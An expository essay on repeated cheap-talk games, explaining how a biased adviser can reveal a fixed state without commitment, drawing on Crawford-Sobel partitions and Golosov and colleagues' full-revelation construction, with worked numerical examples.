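# Repeated cheap talk: when a biased adviser can reveal everything without commitment

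## Cheap talk, commitment and repetition

Cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, binds nobody and can't be verified. Game theorists study it with two players. The sender knows some fact and sends a message to the receiver, who doesn't know the fact but has to choose an action that affects them both. When the two want exactly the same thing, there is little to explain. The harder cases are those where they want slightly different things and both know it, because the receiver then has a reason to doubt the message.

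A client saving for retirement must decide what share of the savings to put into stocks. A financial adviser, who has studied the markets and the client's circumstances, knows which share would be best for the client. But the adviser earns a commission on stock funds and so would like the client to hold a little more than that. The best share for the client is the *state*, θ. The adviser sends a *message*, and the client then chooses a share, which is the *action*, y. The *bias*, b, is the distance between the adviser's ideal action and the client's in the same state. If 60% is best for the client and the adviser would like to see 68%, the bias is 0.08. The client knows the bias but not the state. The adviser is also called the sender, and the sender's *type* is the state the sender has observed, so "type 0.6" is the adviser who has learned that 60% is best.

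### A single meeting

The standard model of one such meeting comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In its simplest version the state lies between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely, and each player loses the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal:

receiver's payoff = −(y − θ)²

sender's payoff = −(y − θ − b)², with b > 0.

The players' interests overlap in that both want a higher action when the state is higher. Talk can't work without some overlap of this kind. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the contrasting case of a job applicant who wants the highest possible wage whatever their ability. Applicants of every ability would send whichever message brought the highest wage, so employers learn nothing from words alone.

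Theorists predict play by looking for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, defines it by three conditions. Each type of sender sends a message that is best for it, given how the receiver responds to messages. The receiver takes the action that is best for it, given its beliefs about the state. The receiver forms those beliefs from the sender's strategy by Bayes's rule after every message that some type sends. When the players meet repeatedly, the same conditions must hold after every possible history of messages and actions.

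There is always a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the client learns nothing from the adviser. If the client ignores the adviser and acts on prior beliefs, which here means choosing y = 1/2, then the message has no effect and the adviser may as well say the same thing in every state. The client is then right to ignore it. Sobel notes that babbling remains an equilibrium even when the two players' interests are identical. It becomes important when the game repeats, because the adviser can always carry out a threat to babble.

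*Full revelation*, in which the client ends up knowing the true state, is the other extreme. It fails in a single meeting because the adviser would gain by exaggerating. Suppose the client believed every report and acted on it. An adviser of type θ who told the truth would get the action θ, which is b below their ideal, and would lose b². By claiming to be type θ + b, they would get their ideal and lose nothing. Every type up to 1 − b could tell this lie. The client can't fix this by subtracting b from each report, because the adviser would then add 2b.

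The argument depends on the adviser having a nearby state to claim. Wolitzky gives an example with only four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. Full revelation fails there too, because type 0 loses (3/16)² by being honest and only (1/16)² by claiming to be 1/4. But if the bias is 1/8 or less, the smallest upward lie overshoots the adviser's ideal by at least as much as honesty falls short of it, so the adviser has no reason to lie. In general, a type gains nothing by claiming to be another that is 2b or more above it, and it never wants to claim to be a lower one. With a continuum of states, nearby lies are always available. The constructions for repeated meetings avoid this problem by leaving the adviser only distant lies at the crucial moment.

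Advice can also be honest but vague, which puts it between babbling and full revelation. Suppose the adviser can bring about two actions in equilibrium, a and a′, with a < a′. Some type t must be indifferent between them, and with quadratic losses this means that its ideal action, t + b, is halfway between them. Types below t prefer a and types above t prefer a′. So a client who hears a message leading to a can infer that the state is at most t, and therefore chooses an action no higher than t. The lower action is then at least b below the halfway point, so the two actions are at least 2b apart. Only finitely many actions that far apart can fit between 0 and 1. So although the state may take infinitely many values, the adviser can give only finitely many distinct pieces of advice, each of which amounts to naming an interval that contains the state.

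The lengths of the intervals follow from the same indifference condition. Let the cutoffs be 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. A client who learns only the interval chooses its midpoint. The type at a cutoff tᵢ must be indifferent between the midpoint below and the midpoint above, so tᵢ + b lies halfway between the two, which simplifies to

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before it because the adviser is biased upward. A type on the boundary between two intervals wants a somewhat higher action. It would claim to be in the upper interval if that interval were not long enough for its midpoint to overshoot the action it wants. High advice must therefore be vaguer than low advice to be credible.

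If the first interval has length ℓ, the N lengths add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, and this sum must equal 1. There is room for a first interval of positive length only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), which studies advice given after a public report, states the same condition as a series of thresholds on the bias b. Two intervals require b below 1/4, three require b below 1/12, and four require b below 1/24. When b is 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium. An adviser who wants the client to hold 25 percentage points too much in stocks therefore cannot tell the client anything useful, even though both would be better off if the client held more in some states than in others.

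The case b = 1/12 is worth working through, partly because *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission* (Golosov, Skreta and colleagues, 2013) uses it as the one-shot comparison. Three intervals just fail to fit, since 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/12 = 1, which leaves the first interval with no length. With two intervals, the first has length 1/2 − 2b = 1/3, so the adviser reports whether the state lies in [0, 1/3] or [1/3, 1], and the client chooses 1/6 or 2/3 respectively. Type 1/3 is indifferent between these actions because its ideal action, 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, is 3/12 from each.

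Babbling is still an equilibrium at this bias. More generally, if N intervals can fit then so can any smaller number, and theory alone does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Most authors focus on the finest partition. Wolitzky cites an argument in its favour by Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008). Since everyone expects the adviser to exaggerate, an adviser in the lowest state should be able to say so and be believed. Under babbling at b = 1/12, the lowest type would gain from doing this, because its ideal action is 1/12 and the client would choose 0 instead of 1/2. In the two-interval equilibrium it would not gain.

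The broad shape of these results does not depend on uniform states and squared losses. Crawford and Sobel prove that equilibria are partitions for a wide class of preferences in which higher states call for higher actions and the sender always prefers a higher action than the receiver does. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in their proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

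### What commitment would change

With squared losses, the client's expected loss is the average variance of the state after the message. At b = 1/12, this is 1/12 under babbling and 1/36 with two intervals. Wolitzky shows that the adviser's expected loss is the same quantity plus b². The client always acts on the average of the states that fit the message, so the average action over all states is 1/2 whatever the adviser does, and exaggeration cannot raise it in equilibrium. The adviser can influence only how much uncertainty remains and, like the client, would prefer less of it.

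Before learning the state, the adviser would be glad to be honest, because its expected loss would fall from 5/144 in the two-interval equilibrium to 1/144. Once it learns the state, however, each type is tempted to shade its report, and the client knows this. The adviser lacks *commitment*, the power to bind itself publicly to a disclosure rule before seeing the state and to be held to that rule afterwards. The rule might be to report everything, to say nothing, or to report only whether the state is above some level. The receiver can still respond to the report as it likes. Economists call this setting Bayesian persuasion, after work by Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), and the most a sender can obtain in it is the *commitment payoff*. The adviser's best rule is complete honesty, but with other preferences the best rule often hides something. A later section calculates the commitment payoff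 in such cases.

Commitment of this kind is a strong assumption. An adviser could perhaps approximate it by letting an outside auditor run a published formula on the client's file, but most advisers don't. This raises the question of whether a long relationship can substitute for commitment.

### What repetition adds

In a repeated game, the *discount factor*, δ, measures how much players value later payoffs relative to earlier ones. A payoff one period from now is worth δ times the same payoff today, and a payoff two periods from now is worth δ² times as much. A player with δ = 0 is myopic, caring only about the present, while one with δ close to 1 is patient. In games without an end, authors usually multiply the discounted sum by 1 − δ, so that receiving the same payoff in every period is worth exactly that payoff. Many results on repeated advice concern the *patient limit*, meaning what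 happens to equilibrium payoffs as δ approaches 1.

Repetition helps in part because the receiver, who cannot verify any single report, can judge whether the reports are plausible as a whole. A client who hears every quarter for ten years that this is an excellent quarter for stocks will eventually notice that not all quarters can be excellent. *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2012) makes the same point about an expert whose reviews are always glowing. The decision maker knows roughly how often good projects come along, and will start to discount praise that comes more often than that.

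The adviser can also influence the client by making later advice depend on earlier actions. If the client ignores a recommendation, the adviser can babble from then on, giving no useful advice. This *trigger strategy* is credible because babbling is itself an equilibrium. It lets the adviser ask the client to take actions that are not the client's best choice at the time, in return for information later.

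*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) shows that repetition can help even when the adviser never learns whether the client followed the advice, and so cannot base later advice on what the client did. The client can still count how often each message arrives. This limits the adviser's lies enough to achieve part of what commitment would, provided that the players are patient and we allow very small departures from optimal play.

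### A state that stays fixed and a state that changes

How useful these tools are depends on whether the adviser's information changes over time. The advice may concern a fixed fact that the adviser learned at the first meeting, such as the right long-run share of stocks for this client, or something that changes, such as the market outlook each quarter. The two main results on repeated advice without commitment each cover one of these cases.

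In Golosov and colleagues' model, the state θ takes a value between 0 and 1 and stays fixed. The adviser observes it, and the two players then meet for a finite number of periods, with a message and an action in each. Counting reports does not help here, because there is only one fact to report and an honest adviser and a liar may both repeat the same message every period. Once the client learns θ, the adviser has nothing left to withhold and can no longer credibly threaten to babble, so the adviser must get whatever it wants in exchange for the truth before revealing it. Even so, Golosov and colleagues prove that a patient adviser can reveal the state completely in finite time, under conditions on the bias, the length of the relationship and the client's initial beliefs.

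Renault and colleagues let the state change. They assume that the game has no end, that there are finitely many states, and that the state follows a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. They also assume that the chain can eventually pass from any state to any other. The chain's *invariant distribution* is the long-run share of time that it spends in each state. Suppose the next quarter is good with probability 0.9 after a good quarter and 0.3 after a bad one. In the long run, 75% of quarters are good. A client who learns that this quarter is good can expect the next to be good with probability 0.9 instead of 0.75, but the probability that the quarter ten quarters ahead is good is still about 0.75.

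Information in this setting goes out of date, which changes the incentives on both sides. The client can run the frequency check by comparing the adviser's reports with the three-in-four benchmark. The adviser always has new information to withhold, however much it has already disclosed, so it can always threaten to babble. But the client never learns anything once and for all. Renault and colleagues therefore ask which average payoffs patient players can reach, whereas Golosov and colleagues ask whether and when the truth comes out.

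### Why the receiver must not see its payoffs

Both models assume that the receiver does not observe its own payoffs during the game. This assumption is essential in the fixed-state model. The client's payoff is −(y − θ)², so anyone who knows the payoff and the action knows how far the action was from the state. A client could put nothing into stocks in the first period, observe a loss of 0.36, conclude that θ is 0.6, and have no need for an adviser. Golosov and colleagues therefore let the receiver see its payoffs only at the end. They point out that payoffs could instead arrive during play with so much noise that they carry no information about the state.

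If the state changes over time, a client who saw the payoffs would still need the adviser, because the next state would be unknown. But the client could then detect each past lie, and a much older argument would apply. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, analyse a game of this kind, in which a new, independent state arises in each period and the players can observe it afterwards. The usual folk theorem holds, so patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. The client believes the adviser until the first lie and never again after it, and this threat keeps a patient adviser honest. Kivinen and Kuzmics question the punishment, because once babbling has begun both players would rather forgive and start afresh. They show that outcomes close to the client's best cannot be sustained if the players can renegotiate.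 When payoffs are hidden, by contrast, the client never catches any particular lie and can judge the adviser only by the pattern of reports.

How well the assumption of hidden payoffs fits depends on the relationship. Someone saving for a distant retirement may not find out for decades whether holding 60% in stocks was right, and one good or bad year is little evidence either way. A client who trades every week and gets a monthly statement knows much more, and models with hidden payoffs probably understate what repetition can do in that case.

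## Learning a fixed state in stages: why intervals fail and distant types can be separated

When the state never changes, the adviser has only one fact to disclose, but can disclose it gradually over a long relationship. In the model of Golosov and colleagues, the players interact for T periods, can respond to every earlier message and action, and may discount the future at different rates. The worked examples have two periods, and, as in the single meeting, all states are equally likely and losses are squared. Unless the adviser is myopic, each player's total payoff is the undiscounted sum of the payoffs from both periods.

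Golosov and colleagues call an equilibrium fully revealing if every type has disclosed its state by some date no later than T, so that the receiver's action equals the state from then on. This can never happen in an *interval equilibrium*, in which the types that send the same message always form an interval. Advice in a single meeting amounts to naming an interval, and in an interval equilibrium repeated advice narrows it. For example, the adviser might tell the client in January that the right share of stocks is above 25% and in February that it is below 46%.

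### Why narrowing the interval stops short

Suppose that repeatedly splitting intervals could reveal the state completely. Then there is a last period in which some interval splits. Just before that period, the receiver knows only that θ lies in an interval of positive length. The types in that interval then separate completely, and the receiver chooses y = θ in that period and every later one. A type that exaggerates slightly gains the same amount in each of these periods as it would in a single meeting. With discounting, the factor 1 + δ + δ² + … multiplies the losses from both truth and lying, so it cancels. This leaves the truth-telling condition for a single meeting, which nearby types violate regardless of the length of the relationship or the sender's patience.

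A threat to babble does not help either, because after the last split there is no more information to withhold. The receiver therefore takes the best action given the interval it knows the state lies in.

The same reasoning shows that if babbling is the only equilibrium of a single meeting, it is also the only interval equilibrium of the repeated game. With uniform states, the upper piece at the last split must be 4b longer than the lower one, as in a single meeting, so the interval being split must be longer than 4b. When b is 1/4 or more, no part of [0, 1] is that long, so there can be no last split and therefore no split at all. For the wider class of preferences, Golosov and colleagues rely on a corollary from Crawford and Sobel, which implies that if part of the range can be split, so can the whole.

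### Finer intervals in two periods

Splits before the last one need not satisfy the one-shot condition, so repetition has some value even when advice takes the form of intervals. At b = 1/12, an adviser in a single meeting can report only whether the state is below or above 1/3. With two periods, Golosov and colleagues construct an equilibrium with three intervals. In period one, the adviser reports whether the state is below or above 0.2482. If it is below, the client chooses 0.124 in both periods and learns nothing more. If it is above, the client chooses 0.624 in period one, and in period two the adviser reports whether the state is below or above 0.4574. The client then chooses 0.353 or 0.729.

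The later split follows the one-shot rule, since the pieces have lengths 0.209 and 0.543, which differ by 4b = 1/3. The earlier split does not, because the middle interval is shorter than the bottom one. In a single meeting, the types just below 0.2482 would claim to be in the middle interval. Type 0.2482 has an ideal action of 0.3315, so it much prefers the middle interval's 0.353 to 0.124. But to get 0.353 in period two, it must first accept 0.624 in period one, which is far above its ideal. Its total loss is 0.086 either way, so it is indifferent. The poor early action makes better-informed action possible later, and Golosov and colleagues use this device again, in a much more elaborate form, for a patient sender.

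Over the two periods the client loses 0.0520 and the adviser 0.0659. If they played the best one-shot equilibrium twice, they would lose 0.0556 and 0.0694. The client's improvement is about 6%, and it comes entirely in period two. In period one the client loses more than in a single meeting, 0.037 instead of 0.028, because the first report is less informative. An earlier version of the paper rounded the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.458 and gave the two-period losses as 0.0517 and 0.065.

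In a single meeting, under the usual assumptions, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before they know the state. Golosov and colleagues show that this can fail with two periods, using an example with b = 0.08. A single meeting then allows three intervals, with cutoffs at 0.013 and 0.347. If the adviser names one of them in period one and adds nothing in period two, the client's total loss is 0.0527. Another two-period equilibrium ends with four intervals, with cutoffs at 0.0056, 0.015 and 0.345, but the client's loss is about 0.0530, and the adviser does slightly worse too. The extra cutoff separates a small range of types near zero only in period two, which requires a vaguer report in period one. The client loses more from the vaguer report than they gain from the later distinction.

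### Pooling the extremes

To do much better, the sender has to give up intervals, and the sender's preferences over sequences of actions make this possible. Take two sequences, (y₁, y₂) and (z₁, z₂). For type θ, the loss from the first minus the loss from the second is

(y₁² + y₂² − z₁² − z₂²) − 2(θ + b)(y₁ + y₂ − z₁ − z₂).

This is linear in θ, with a slope that depends only on the two totals, so the higher the type, the more it favours the sequence with the higher total, and hence the higher average. In a single meeting the average is the action, so the action must rise with the state and types sort into intervals. With two periods, only the average has to rise, and the action in a given period can rise and then fall as the state increases. A very low type and a very high type can therefore send the same message for a while.

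Golosov and colleagues illustrate this with a piano teacher. A parent wants to spend an amount on lessons that matches the child's talent, θ, and the teacher would like the parent to spend more. They set the teacher's bias at 0.256, just above 1/4, so the teacher could convey nothing in one meeting, or over two periods with interval advice. But the teacher can call the child "interesting" in period one if the child's talent is at the very bottom or the very top, and explain in period two which it is.

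| Talent | Period one | Parent spends | Period two | Parent spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.0581 | "interesting" | 0.253 | "awful" | 0.029 |
| 0.0581 to 0.9823 | "average" | 0.52 | "average" | 0.52 |
| above 0.9823 | "interesting" | 0.253 | "great" | 0.991 |

The parent always spends the best amount given what the teacher has said. The average talent of "interesting" children is 0.253, and about three quarters of them are at the bottom. Average spending over the two periods rises with talent, from 0.14 to 0.52 to 0.62, but spending in period one does not.

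The teacher of a child at the lower cutoff would like the parent to spend 0.314. If the teacher says "average", the parent spends 0.52 in both periods. If the teacher says "interesting", the parent spends 0.253 in period one and 0.029 in period two. By saying "interesting" instead of "average", the teacher gains 0.039 in period one and loses the same amount in period two. The teacher of a child at the upper cutoff would like the parent to spend 1.238. By saying "interesting", this teacher loses about 0.45 in period one and recovers it in period two, when the parent spends 0.991. Once the parent knows that the child is "interesting", the teacher has no reason to misreport which kind it is. Even for the best of the "awful" children, the teacher wants only 0.314, which is below 0.51, the halfway point between 0.029 and 0.991, so the teacher prefers 0.029.

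Golosov and colleagues assume that the parent responds to any unexpected message by spending 0.52. But a teacher who had called a weak child "interesting" would then do better to send an unexpected message in period two, since 0.52 is closer to 0.314 than 0.029 is. The equilibrium holds if the parent instead treats any unexpected message at that point as "awful".

The teacher's total loss is 0.275 and the parent's 0.144, compared with 0.298 and 0.167 under babbling. Over 90% of parents hear only that their child is average, and they spend almost what they would have with no advice. The gain comes from the remaining 8% or so, mostly in period two. Squared losses penalize large mistakes heavily, so identifying the few children for whom 0.5 is badly wrong helps a good deal. No interval equilibrium improves on babbling at this bias, so pooling distant types can make both players better off than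 any interval equilibrium does.

The idea of pooling distant types who will later be willing to separate comes from Krishna and Morgan's *The art of conversation* (2004), as Golosov and colleagues acknowledge. In that paper's model, the receiver acts only once, after the two players talk face to face and the sender then writes a report. In almost all cases, this game has an equilibrium that both players prefer, before the state is known, to every equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game, even when the bias is so large that one-shot talk would convey nothing.

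*Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) describes the equilibrium with pooled extremes. Types in a middle interval identify themselves and the conversation ends. If the sender does not claim to be in the middle, the players hold a lottery whose outcome neither controls, for instance by each naming a random number at the same moment and letting the sum decide. With some probability the conversation then stops, and the receiver acts knowing only that the state is extreme. Otherwise the sender reports whether the state is low or high. This works for biases up to 1/√8, or about 0.354.

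The piano teacher's equilibrium works the same way, with a second period in place of the lottery. The teacher's total loss from 0.253 followed by 0.029 is twice the expected loss from a fair coin toss between the two amounts. Two equal periods fix the odds at one half, so the example works only up to a bias of 0.256. A longer relationship could reproduce other odds if the teacher separated the extremes earlier or later than halfway through. For a single action, Chen and colleagues also find that more rounds of talk keep helping when the bias is between 1/8 and 1/√8, at least among equilibria in which one of the two messages always ends the conversation.

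When the receiver acts more than once, the sender can also use a trigger strategy. The 2011 version of Golosov and colleagues' paper adds such a threat to the piano example. The teacher now tells the parent of an "interesting" child to spend 0.2615 and will babble in period two if the parent refuses. The pool's cutoffs shift slightly, to 0.0642 and 0.9919, and without the threat the parent would spend only 0.140. The parent obeys because overspending once hurts far less than not finding out whether the child is awful or great. The teacher's loss falls to 0.2674 and the parent's to 0.1409. The parent gains despite following bad advice because the pool now contains fewer of the best children, for whom 0.26 is much too little.

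### Separable groups and the 2b rule

Even after the piano teacher has separated the extremes, the parent knows only an interval. For the receiver to learn the exact state, each pool must contain finitely many types, far enough apart that each type would rather tell the truth than pass for another. Golosov and colleagues call such a set a *separable group*.

The distance required is the one that allows honesty in a single meeting when the states are few and far apart. Once the receiver knows the group, type k compares a loss of b² from the truth with one of (k′ − k − b)² from claiming to be k′. Truth is at least as good when

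(k′ − k)(k′ − k − 2b) ≥ 0,

which holds if k′ is below k or at least 2b above it. A group is therefore separable if its members are all at least 2b apart. No interval can meet this condition, however short it is. Four points spread over [0, 1] can, if the bias is small enough.

The remaining difficulty is to divide a continuum of types into such groups so that each type is willing to join its own. This is easiest with a myopic sender. Golosov and colleagues use two kinds of group:

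{1/8 − ε, 3/8 + ε, 4/8 + ε, 1 − ε} for each ε from 0 to 1/8, and

{1/8 + ε, 7/8 − ε} for each ε between 0 and 1/4.

For example, when ε = 0.05, the group of four is {0.075, 0.425, 0.55, 0.95}. Together, the groups cover every state from 0 to 1. The sender names its group in period one and its type in period two.

The members of each group average 1/2. Since all states are equally likely, and every member of a group moves at the same speed as ε changes, the receiver considers the members equally likely and chooses 0.5 whichever group the sender names. If the sender's message belongs to no group, the receiver keeps its prior beliefs and also chooses 0.5. A sender who cares only about today's action is then indifferent between all messages, so it is willing to name the right group. In period two, each type prefers revealing itself to claiming to be any other member of its group. The receiver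 interprets an unexpected message as coming from the lowest member, which no type would want to be mistaken for. The receiver does what is best for it in each period, so no threats are needed and its patience does not matter.

The construction uses groups of four because of the types near the middle. Pairs placed symmetrically around 1/2 would also average 1/2, but a pair such as 0.49 and 0.51 would be too close to separate. Each group instead combines a type just below the middle with one just above it, and balances them with two outer types. The two central members are then exactly 1/8 apart for every ε, and no two members of any group are closer than that. The construction therefore works when 2b is less than 1/8, that is, for any bias below 1/16.

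An adviser with a bias of 0.05 can thus tell the client the exact share of stocks in the second meeting. In a single meeting, the adviser could only have named one of three intervals. In period one, however, the adviser only names a group, which is of no practical use, so the client loses 1/12, as under babbling. If the adviser instead named one of three intervals in every period, the client would lose only 0.016 per period. A client who doesn't discount the future is therefore better off with the exact truth only if the relationship lasts at least six periods.

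### Why a sender who looks ahead joins the wrong group

The myopic sender names the right group only because it has nothing to gain from naming a different one. Once it cares at all about period two, it can gain by lying. Golosov and colleagues show this with type 3/8 at a bias of 1/16, the largest the groups allow. If the sender is honest, it names the group {1/8, 3/8, 4/8, 1}, and the receiver chooses 1/2 in period one and 3/8 in period two. The sender's ideal action is 7/16, so it loses 1/256 in period two. Suppose instead that it names the group with ε = 1/16, which is {1/16, 7/16, 9/16, 15/16}, and then claims to be type 7/16. The receiver still chooses 1/2 in period one but chooses 7/16, the sender's ideal action, in period two. The lie does not affect period one and raises the sender's total payoff by δ/256, so the sender prefers to lie for any δ above zero.

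The problem is general. In a separable group, no type gains by passing for a distant member of its own group, but it may still gain by joining a neighbour's group at the start. If the first action is 0.5 for everyone, any type up to 1 − b can get its ideal action in period two by choosing the group that contains θ + b, so the one-shot incentive to exaggerate now affects the first message instead of the second.

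The sender can do this because it knows the exact state from the beginning. In *Dynamic learning and strategic communication*, Ivanov instead lets the receiver decide what the sender learns in each period, and proves that the receiver can then learn the state exactly and get its best possible payoff. As Golosov and colleagues describe the method, the sender first learns only which separable group contains the state, and learns the exact state only if it reports the group truthfully. A sender that does not yet know whether the state is 3/8 or 4/8 cannot aim for the action just above the one for its true state.

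An adviser who already knows the client's best share needs another reason to name the right group, and only the client's early actions can be adjusted to provide one. If the first action is the same for every group, a type that overstates its state by a small amount d cuts its period-two loss from b² to (b − d)², a saving of about 2bd. The early actions must therefore differ between neighbouring groups by enough that the lie adds 2bd to a patient adviser's period-one loss. The client might not choose such actions unprompted, so a patient adviser may also need to threaten to babble.

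## Full revelation by a patient sender when the state never changes

Golosov and colleagues find early actions that give even a perfectly patient sender a reason to name the right group. Their Theorem 1 assumes squared losses and two players who do not discount the future. For any bias b of 1/61 or less, there is an open set of prior beliefs and a horizon T* such that a fully revealing equilibrium exists whenever the game lasts at least T* periods. Because the set is open, a fully revealing equilibrium still exists after any small enough change in the receiver's initial belief. They write that they initially expected to prove the opposite.

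The theorem is only an existence result, but its proof constructs the equilibrium explicitly. In every period the sender recommends an action. At first, a few widely separated types of sender make the same recommendation, so the receiver learns only that the state is one of these few. The early recommendations are bad for the receiver, who follows them because otherwise the sender will never reveal the true state. Later, the sender recommends the exact state in every remaining period.

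### Four intervals and two kinds of pair

The construction divides [0, 1] into four intervals at the points θ₁ < θ₂ < θ₃. Each type θ in [0, θ₁] forms a g-pair with a type g(θ) in [θ₂, θ₃], and each type θ in [θ₁, θ₂] forms an h-pair with a type h(θ) in [θ₃, 1]. The two types in a pair send the same messages until the date they reveal the truth.

In both kinds of pair, the high partner falls as the low partner rises, and the gap between them shrinks exponentially. With s as a label that runs through the pairs,

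g-pairs: high partner θ₃ − sb, gap θ₃e^(−s), for s from 0 to 2;

h-pairs: high partner 1 − sb, gap (1 − θ₁)e^(−s), for s from 0 to c.

The number c is the width of the top interval divided by the bias b, and it solves (2e^c − c − 2)e² + c = 1/b. The third interval is always 2b wide.

Suppose that the adviser wants the client to hold one percentage point more in stocks than is best, so b = 0.01. By the formulas, the cuts are at 0.826, 0.958 and 0.978. The lowest interval covers more than four fifths of the states, and the partners of those states all lie between 0.958 and 0.978. State 0 pairs with 0.978, state 0.289 with 0.975 and state 0.826 with 0.958. Among the h-pairs, 0.926 pairs with 0.990, and the closest two partners are 0.958 and 0.978.

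### The timeline

With time measured as in Golosov and colleagues, the sender reveals the truth at time 2 if the state is in a g-pair and at the later time T − τ if it is in an h-pair. Before that, the sender recommends action u₁ and then u₂ for a g-pair, and v₁ and then v₂ for an h-pair. Each pair has its own values of these actions. The fractions α₀ and α, with α₀ no larger than α, determine when the recommendations change.

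| Time | g-pairs recommend | h-pairs recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2α₀ | u₁ | v₁ |
| 2α₀ to 2α | u₁ | v₂ |
| 2α to 2 | u₂ | v₂ |
| 2 to T − τ | the true state | v₂ |
| T − τ to T | the true state | the true state |

These dates need not be whole numbers, so Golosov and colleagues multiply them by five. If a date is still not a whole number, they use a public lottery to choose between the two nearest periods. For b = 0.01, a horizon of nine, or 45 periods after multiplying, satisfies their conditions.

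An adviser who knows that 0.289 is the best share then recommends 0.900 for nine periods and 1.059 for one period, and tells the truth from period 11 on. (The model allows any action, and a share above 1 would mean borrowing to buy stocks.) An adviser whose state is 0.975 makes the same recommendations through period 10. If the state is 0.926 or 0.990, the adviser also recommends 0.900 for nine periods, but then recommends 0.962 and reveals the state only after period 25 or 26. A client who hears 0.900 at the first meeting therefore faces four possible states. The two kinds of pair overlap by design, for a reason that concerns the receiver.

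In longer games, the players can babble for a while at the beginning or lengthen every phase in proportion. Only the ratios between the phases' lengths matter.

### What keeps the sender honest

The sender must have no reason to pass for a nearby type, for a type in another interval, or for its own partner.

Overstating the state by a small amount d still saves the sender about 2bd in every period of the truth phase, and the early recommendations must cost it that much more. For types in the lowest interval this gives a differential equation:

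2α u₁′(θ)(u₁(θ) − θ − b) + 2(1 − α) u₂′(θ)(u₂(θ) − θ − b) = (T − 2)b.

The difference u₁ − θ − b is how far the first recommendation lies above the sender's ideal action, and u₁′ is how fast that recommendation rises as the sender claims a higher state. Their product is half the extra loss, per unit of d and per unit of time, that the sender suffers in the first phase by exaggerating. The weight 2α is the length of that phase. The other term on the left is the same quantity for u₂. The right side is half of what the sender saves by exaggerating in the truth phase, which is b per unit of time for T − 2 units.

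In the example, the adviser in state 0.289 has an ideal share of 0.299 but must recommend 0.900, which is far too high even for a biased adviser. Advisers who claim a higher state in the lowest interval must recommend even more. Over 45 periods, the first recommendation contributes 9 × 0.0305 × 0.601 = 0.165 to the left side and the second contributes 1 × 0.244 × 0.761 = 0.185. They add up to the required 35 × 0.01 = 0.35.

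The same recommendations must also deter the high partner, whose ideal is 0.985, so 0.900 is too low for this adviser. The pairs run in opposite directions, with the high partner falling as the low one rises, so that a higher claim within the third interval lowers this recommendation further. The share of 1.059 in period 10 weakens the deterrent, because 1.059 is too high and a higher claim reduces it, but the net effect is again 0.35.

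Subtracting one partner's equation from the other's shows that the partner function must make total early recommendations, 2αu₁ + 2(1 − α)u₂, rise by (T − 2)b each time the gap between partners shrinks by a factor of e. The equation alone would also allow a type's own sequence to be the worst one nearby instead of the best. To exclude this, the total of all actions, 2αu₁ + 2(1 − α)u₂ + (T − 2)θ, must never fall as the state rises within an interval.

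A separate condition is needed to stop the sender from imitating a type in another interval. Because higher types are more inclined to prefer the sequence with the higher total action, it is enough that the types at θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are each indifferent between the two sequences open to them, and that the total action does not drop at these points. Type θ₁, for instance, belongs to both a g-pair and an h-pair, so the two sequences must give it equally good combinations of early recommendations and truth. This requirement fixes τ, the length of the h-pairs' truth phase. In the example, h-pairs get 19.4 periods of truth on average and g-pairs get 35.

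Types above θ₂ have only a weak incentive to tell the truth. Their sequences all have the same total, and each type is indifferent between its own sequence and that of any other type in the top two intervals. For example, an adviser whose state is 0.975 loses nothing by reporting 0.985. Telling the truth is equally good for the adviser, and the equilibrium requires it.

Finally, partners must be willing to separate when the time comes. As in any separable group, they are willing if they are at least 2b apart. The closest h-pair, {θ₂, θ₃}, is exactly 2b apart by design.

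Meeting all these demands takes at least four intervals and two different recommendations before the truth, according to Golosov and colleagues. For any division into four intervals, only one partner function g works. In their equilibrium, the receiver treats an unexpected opening recommendation as coming from the pair {0, θ₃} and ignores any later unexpected message until the truth phase. In the truth phase, the receiver assumes an unexpected message comes from the lower partner. No type gains from sending such messages.

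### Why the receiver follows advice it knows to be bad

The first recommendation narrows the possible states to a few, and the receiver's best guess is their probability-weighted average. The recommendations u₁ and u₂ differ from that guess. Golosov and colleagues believe that no division of the types would make the receiver's best guesses also serve the sender's incentives. So the sender reveals the truth only if the receiver follows the recommendations. If the receiver ever rejects one, the sender babbles for the rest of the game.

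The following example, which is not from the paper, shows the receiver's choice. Suppose the states 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely, and the sender recommends 0.9 for two periods and then reveals the truth. A receiver who follows the advice loses 0.49 per period if the state is 0.2 and 0.01 if it is 0.8, for an average of 0.25 per period and 0.5 in total. A receiver who refuses chooses 0.5 in every period and loses 0.09 each time, which adds up to 0.45 over five periods and 0.54 over six. Following the advice is therefore better if there are at least six periods.

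The receiver's beliefs affect how many periods it takes for following the recommendations to be worthwhile. If the receiver gives the state 0.2 a probability of 0.8, they lose 0.79 over the two bad periods by following, but only 0.058 a period by remaining ignorant, so following is worthwhile only from 14 periods on. If that probability is 0.2, four periods are enough, because high recommendations are easier to follow for a receiver who already thinks the state is probably high.

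The threat is credible because babbling is an equilibrium of the rest of the game. After a refusal, the receiver keeps the beliefs it held at that moment, and the sender repeats its current recommendation. The sender reveals the truth last so that it has something to withhold until then. It needs no threat at that stage because it recommends what the receiver already wants to do.

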